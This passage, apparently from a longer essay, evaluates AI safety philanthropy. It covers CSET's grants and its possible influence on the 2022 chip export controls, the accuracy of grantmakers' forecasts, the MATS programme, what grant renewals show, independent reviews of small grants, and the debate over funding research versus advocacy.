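| Officials will think more about accidents and arms races | Unclear; the chip controls of 2022 aimed to widen America's lead |
| It may be too early to give useful advice | Congress invited CSET's staff to testify, which shows interest but not that the advice was useful |
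| Attention to AI may bring premature regulation | President Biden's 2023 order required safety reports from developers, and President Trump repealed it |
| Open Philanthropy will have to reconsider if Matheny leaves | He left in 2021, and it gave another $38.9 million that August |

The count of reports comes from *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya. If CSET spent its first grant evenly, at $11 million a year, each report cost about $250,000, although the money also paid for briefings, data tools and more than 70 student research assistants.

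A think tank with $55 million would almost certainly publish reports, and Open Philanthropy set no public target for any of CSET's goals, such as a law it should improve or a mistake it should prevent. That is understandable for a grant meant to prepare for unforeseeable events, but it means that almost any busy think tank would have met the goals.

The White House jobs are more impressive. Saif Khan, who wrote many of CSET's papers on computer chips, joined the National Security Council in April 2021, and Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's first fellows, later advised the White House on AI. But at least five of the eight founding staff Open Philanthropy described, including Matheny, had already held government posts, so some would probably have got such jobs anyway.

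Matheny's departure tested one of the funder's stated worries. Open Philanthropy had added $8 million in January 2021, while he was still in charge, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support*. After he left for the White House, Dewey Murdick, CSET's head of data science, took over. Open Philanthropy then gave $38.92 million for three more years (a little less than the newspaper's figure), bringing its total to $101.9 million. It had evidently decided that CSET could do well without Matheny, on whom it had staked so much. Murdick told The Hoya that the new grant was a "huge tangible validation" of CSET's work.

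### Did CSET influence the chip export controls?

If CSET changed any major policy, it was most likely the export controls of 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making advanced chips of its own. *A Seismic Shift*, a paper from the large Washington think tank CSIS, calls this the most expansive export control action in decades.

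CSET's staff had argued for controls of this kind for more than two years. Carrick Flynn recommended tighter controls in a February 2020 CSET paper, and Matheny urged Congress that September to work with America's allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. Khan made a similar case to the Senate in March 2021, the month before joining the National Security Council. Matheny had a senior White House job in technology and national security in 2021 and 2022, so two of the best-known supporters of controls were close to the officials who could impose them.

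CSET also supplied facts that made the policy look workable. One report, which CSET lists among its 2022 work, found that China's military relied on American technology and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea for its AI chips. An official who read it would have had reason to think that cutting off the supply would hurt China's military.

However, the controls had other causes. The Trump administration had already restricted chip sales to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and pressed the Netherlands to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. *New US Export Controls Need Allied Support* (2022), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, attributes the 2022 rule to national security concerns, with human rights also playing a part. A national commission on AI had urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, but Matheny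 was a member, so its advice wasn't wholly independent of CSET. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said publicly that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough.

The administration may also have hired Khan and Matheny because it already wanted a tougher policy. In that case, their appointments would reflect its plans more than cause them.

The rule also differed from what CSET had recommended, which counts against the idea that officials simply adopted a CSET plan. Matheny wanted the allies to act together, but the United States acted first and then had to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to follow. In 2020 Khan and Flynn proposed restricting chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on imported chips, but the 2022 rule also cut off the best AI chips.

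CSET probably had more effect on the details of the controls, and perhaps on their timing, than on the decision to get tougher with China. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) notes that the reasons for the rule's timing had received much less attention than its scope. Any estimate of CSET's influence is a guess without drafts of the rule or interviews with the officials who wrote it.

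Whether the controls were good policy is a separate dispute. *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan, 2022) presented them as a gamble. A year later, Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made chip well beyond what the controls were meant to let China's factories make (CSIS, *Where the Chips Fall*). Supporters can reply that China might have advanced faster without the controls.

The grant is also hard to judge by its original purpose. Open Philanthropy had wanted officials to worry less about superiority, yet the policy most often connected with CSET was an attempt to increase America's lead. A bigger lead might give American companies time to be careful, but it might also convince China that it is in a race. A funder could therefore believe that CSET had a large influence on the controls and still be unsure whether that influence was good.

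### How accurate were the funder's forecasts?

Vague goals are easy to meet, so a dated forecast with a probability would be a better test of a grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, its staff began recording such forecasts in early 2016, three years before the CSET grant. They may have made some about CSET, but the public write-up of the grant contains none.

Open Philanthropy has published the overall record of its forecasts about grants. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 had come due by March 2022. Grantmakers had marked 743 of these true or false, recorded 115 as not assessed, and not yet reviewed the other 487.

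The 743 forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Untrained volunteers in the first year of a forecasting tournament scored 0.21, though on different questions.

The grantmakers' probabilities were generally reasonable. Events they gave a 60% chance, for example, happened about that often. But events they considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time. Although there were only eight forecasts in that group, accurate forecasts would rarely produce so many misses.

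The grantmakers were less good at telling which projects would do well. Prieto suggests that this takes research into each question, whereas the grantmakers made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. More careful forecasts might be better, but they would take time that grantmakers could spend investigating more grants.

Other features of the exercise could make the results look better than they were. The person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and might have been too generous without meaning to. Many forecasts were about modest milestones, such as hiring analysts within three months. Others were about opinions, including an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. The published average also combines AI with causes such as farm animal welfare, whose results are easier to count.

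Few other grantmakers have published anything similar. GiveWell is one that has. It collected its 660 grant forecasts from 2021 to 2023, 198 of which had results, and concluded that its forecasting still needed a lot of work.

### From a Stanford course to MATS

The $250,000 grant of 2019 that led to MATS is the funder's best-known example of a successful small bet. Alexander Berger of Coefficient describes it as support for a student project on AI safety, but what appears to be the original record, Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, dated December 2019, doesn't mention AI or a training programme. According to that record, two academics who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction" planned to spend the money on student research and a series of speakers.

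Just over a year later, Open Philanthropy gave another $1.5 million to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, the group from which MATS grew, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. The grant paid for fellowships and career development as well as teaching. The funder seems to have backed promising people at a good university, some of whom then had an idea that merited much more funding. This is a good argument for small, flexible grants, but it isn't evidence that anyone foresaw MATS in 2019.

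The MATS programme has grown. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows over four years, more than 150 papers, and more than 7,400 citations. About 80% of former fellows work in AI safety or security, a figure that Ryan Kidd of MATS says refers to people who took part before 2025. About 10% of former fellows have co-founded an organisation, such as the evaluator Apollo Research.

It is unclear how many MATS alumni would be working in AI safety without MATS. The programme is hard to get into, with about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, and many of those it accepts were probably heading for the field already. According to an unsigned analysis of a 2025 survey by MATS, the 123 people who answered were mostly engaged and successful, so their results are an upper bound. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger CV and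 24 professional connections. A stronger CV can help one applicant get a job that would otherwise have gone to another, without adding anyone to the field.

Funders could also disagree about which jobs count as a success. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* identifies three former fellows who said they were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful. Two of them were training models at Anthropic. A funder who thinks Anthropic is the most careful of the leading AI companies might welcome this, but one who wants AI development to slow down would not.

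The early $250,000 is also a small part of what MATS has cost. A grant record copied in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists $23.6 million over two years from May 2025. With about 100 fellows twice a year, this grant alone provides about $59,000 per fellow.

MATS could measure its effect better than most organisations because it ranks its applicants and keeps a waiting list. It could check how many of the people who narrowly missed a place went on to work in AI safety. If the figure were 60%, compared with 80% for fellows, MATS would have added about 20 people to the field for every 100 it trained, at roughly $300,000 per person added. The programme might still be good value if it also made the 60 who would have joined the field anyway better at their jobs.

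### Does a renewal show that a grant worked?

Funders and grantees often treat another grant as proof that the last one succeeded, as Murdick did at CSET. In 2026 Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years. It says this is more than twice what it gave Epoch in the previous four years and will help Epoch roughly triple its capacity, expand its work on benchmarks and data, and study the economics of AI.

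A renewal is some evidence that the earlier grants were well spent. Coefficient's grantmakers had four years to watch Epoch's work and could have spent the money elsewhere. They also knew about the dispute over FrontierMath, the mathematics test that OpenAI had secretly commissioned, and still wanted Epoch to grow.

The value of a grant renewal as evidence of good work depends on how often the funder also renews weaker grantees. Suppose a funder renews 90% of its good grantees and 60% of its mediocre ones. If an outsider thinks a grantee has a 50% chance of being good, a renewal should raise that to only 60%. Coefficient hasn't published its renewal rates, and even if it did, an outsider would need another way to tell which grantees were good.

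The size of the Epoch grant is also less remarkable given how fast Coefficient's AI safety funding was growing. The grant comes to almost $23 million a year, between three and four times Epoch's average from Coefficient over the previous four years. But Coefficient's total commitments to AI safety grew about sixfold in a shorter period, from 2024 to 2026. A good grantee could therefore expect a large increase without having done anything new.

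The same people may also judge a grant at the beginning and the end. Luke Muehlhauser investigated CSET's first grant and its August 2021 renewal, and he was one of two grantmakers who recommended the Epoch renewal. His experience helps him spot problems, but he also has a motive to believe he chose well the first time.

Money from funders with different aims would be stronger evidence that the early grants were well spent. Epoch's paying clients include AI companies and investment firms that have no interest in supporting AI safety as a cause, so they presumably find its data useful. CSET has also attracted other donors, though Open Philanthropy's three grants total about as much as CSET's entire reported funding at the time of the 2021 renewal.

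### Why failures are hard to find

Almost everything the public knows about these grants comes from the funder or the grantee. Berger told Semafor in 2026 that Coefficient's early AI bets had "aged really well and look quite prescient". This is a fair judgement of the decision to fund work on AI, which became important much sooner than most people had expected, but it doesn't show whether anyone used the research.

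Some of the best evidence may be secret. Julian Hazell, the former Coefficient grantmaker, says that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe, and admits that he is asking readers to trust him. There can be good reasons for secrecy, since an official who took a think tank's advice may not want it to get the credit, and publicity could end the relationship. But outsiders can't give a funder much credit for results they can't examine, especially as it has less reason to mention its secret failures than its secret successes.

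Published write-ups are also likely to be polite. Staff at CSET and Stanford each reviewed Open Philanthropy's page about their own grant before it went online. This helps catch factual errors, but a grantmaker with serious doubts about a director is unlikely to express them in a document the director will read.

The European AI & Society Fund is more open than most funders about what it has learned. Its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) describes how it gave out €2.4 million in 2025. One lesson is that groups need flexible, lasting support, because many of their court victories took years and they had to adapt as politics changed. Another is that practical help can be more useful than money. When the European Commission proposed simplifying its technology laws, the fund paid a legal academic to identify the protections most worth defending, and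 grantees could use this analysis in negotiations.

These lessons are plausible, but all five support what the fund was already doing, and the fund doesn't describe any grant that failed. It received 325 proposals for one set of grants and funded 15. It could learn more by finding out what happened to some of the other 310, or by comparing grantees that had flexible funding with those funded for a single project.

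### An outside review of small grants

Nuño Sempere, a researcher who studies forecasting and evaluation, did a rare independent check. His *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) reviews two rounds of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which went mostly to individuals with speculative projects. In the larger round, the fund gave $875,150 to 21 grantees and published its reasons (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019).

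At least two years after each grant, Sempere searched Google and two online forums for the grantee's work and compared what he found with what the fund had expected. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
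| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), accounting for 41% of the money, met or exceeded expectations. There was very little information about six others, and if all of those had gone well, the success rate would be 74%. When Sempere followed up on some of the grants that seemed to have produced nothing, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

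The two grants he describes publicly show how much judgement the ratings required. The YouTuber Robert Miles received $39,000 and did better than expected because his average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. A $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow met expectations because it kept the centre open until it could cover its own costs. Neither result shows that the grant made AI safer, and a project that achieved little could still get a good rating if the fund's expectations were low.

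For a fund that takes risks, it may be about right for half of the grants to fall short. If every speculative grant succeeded, the fund would probably be turning down too many unusual ideas. A hits-based funder needs to know how valuable its best grants were, which a count of successes doesn't measure.

Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done such a review. He kept the full version private, sharing it with some of the fund's managers, because a harsh and possibly mistaken public verdict could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. That concern is stronger for a student with a small grant than for an organisation with a $55 million grant. A funder could protect individuals by publishing only totals, as Sempere did.

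### Too much research and too little advocacy?

Even if most of the individual grants were reasonable, funders may have chosen the wrong mix. Jason Green-Lowe, whose Center for AI Policy closed after the main AI safety funders turned it down, argues that these funders have paid for too much research and too little advocacy. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), Green-Lowe estimates that US AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate and says the ratio should be reversed.

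Green-Lowe counted staff using organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, classing people with titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers and those with titles such as "communications director" as advocates. Green-Lowe divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. The total was 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate.

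Many of these decisions were quick guesses, and outsiders can't check them because Green-Lowe hasn't published the list of people. The count excludes Epoch AI's 22 staff and the ten at Green-Lowe's own centre. Adding Epoch's staff as researchers and the centre's as advocates would change the ratio only slightly, to 3.4 to one. Researchers also do some advocacy, but Green-Lowe estimates that even if they spend a tenth of their time on it, the ratio is still almost three to one.

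The argument for reversing the ratio is that research affects AI companies only after somebody turns a finding into a proposal and somebody else persuades politicians to adopt it. On this view, dedicated researchers are useful in a large field, but a small one would do better to have everyone working on proposals and advocacy. Green-Lowe found that many congressional offices lacked basic facts, which could be supplied without new research. At least five were surprised to learn in December 2024 that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers, and one official asked for material explaining what a data centre was.

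The comparison with surveyors is limited because any number of people can use the same paper. Green-Lowe's count of advocates leaves out the officials, journalists and company staff who can also act on a good report. The right ratio also depends on how much each extra person achieves, which nobody has measured.

The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, makes a similar case in *The Current Bottleneck Is Political Will, Not Research* (2026), but warns that running such a group gives readers a reason to discount the argument. The essay cites a count showing that 84 of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry and 12 with civil society. It also says that funders are wrong to reject advocacy groups for duplicating each other, because politicians are more likely to believe something they hear from several independent people.

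The same essay cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small amount. The author concludes that advocates must repeat their message many times, but a sceptical funder might conclude that advocacy is an expensive way to change minds.

Funders mainly worry that advocacy can backfire, since a bad campaign can make enemies while a bad paper usually just goes unread. One reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* thought this had already happened, because advocates worked with the Biden administration and its adoption of some of their ideas was enough to turn Republicans against them. Others replied that the opposition was weak and that some Republicans in Congress were supporting protections for AI whistleblowers. Green-Lowe agreed that it had been careless to push for an executive order with only one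 party's support, and wants advocates to insist on sponsors from both.

That answer makes the choice of advocates more important. A funder that can't tell a careful campaign from a careless one might reasonably prefer to fund research. But research groups can cause a backlash too, as RAND did with its part in Biden's order.

Another objection is that good ideas must exist before anyone can promote them. A commenter on *Protesting Now for AI Regulation might be more Impactful than AI Governance* doubted that experts had worked out most of the policies, and thought much of the technical side still needed research. Green-Lowe answers that several proposals, such as requiring an outside check before a company releases its most expensive models, are already clearly better than doing nothing.

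The answer for the early grants depends on the date. In 2021 Muehlhauser wrote that there was still no consensus on how to respond to AI, or even on whether speeding up its development would be good or bad. By 2023 he had a list of policies he tentatively supported. When Open Philanthropy launched CSET in 2019, a large team of advocates would have had little to ask for, so it made sense to pay for research first. That reason was much weaker by 2025, when Green-Lowe made the count.

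Tax law also gives American funders a reason to favour research. It limits lobbying by charities and imposes a penalty tax on private foundations' grants earmarked for lobbying. But much of what Green-Lowe counts as advocacy, such as talking to journalists or explaining to an official how AI models work, isn't legally lobbying. Tax law can therefore explain why foundations pay for few lobbyists, but not why research groups employ so few people to brief officials on their findings.
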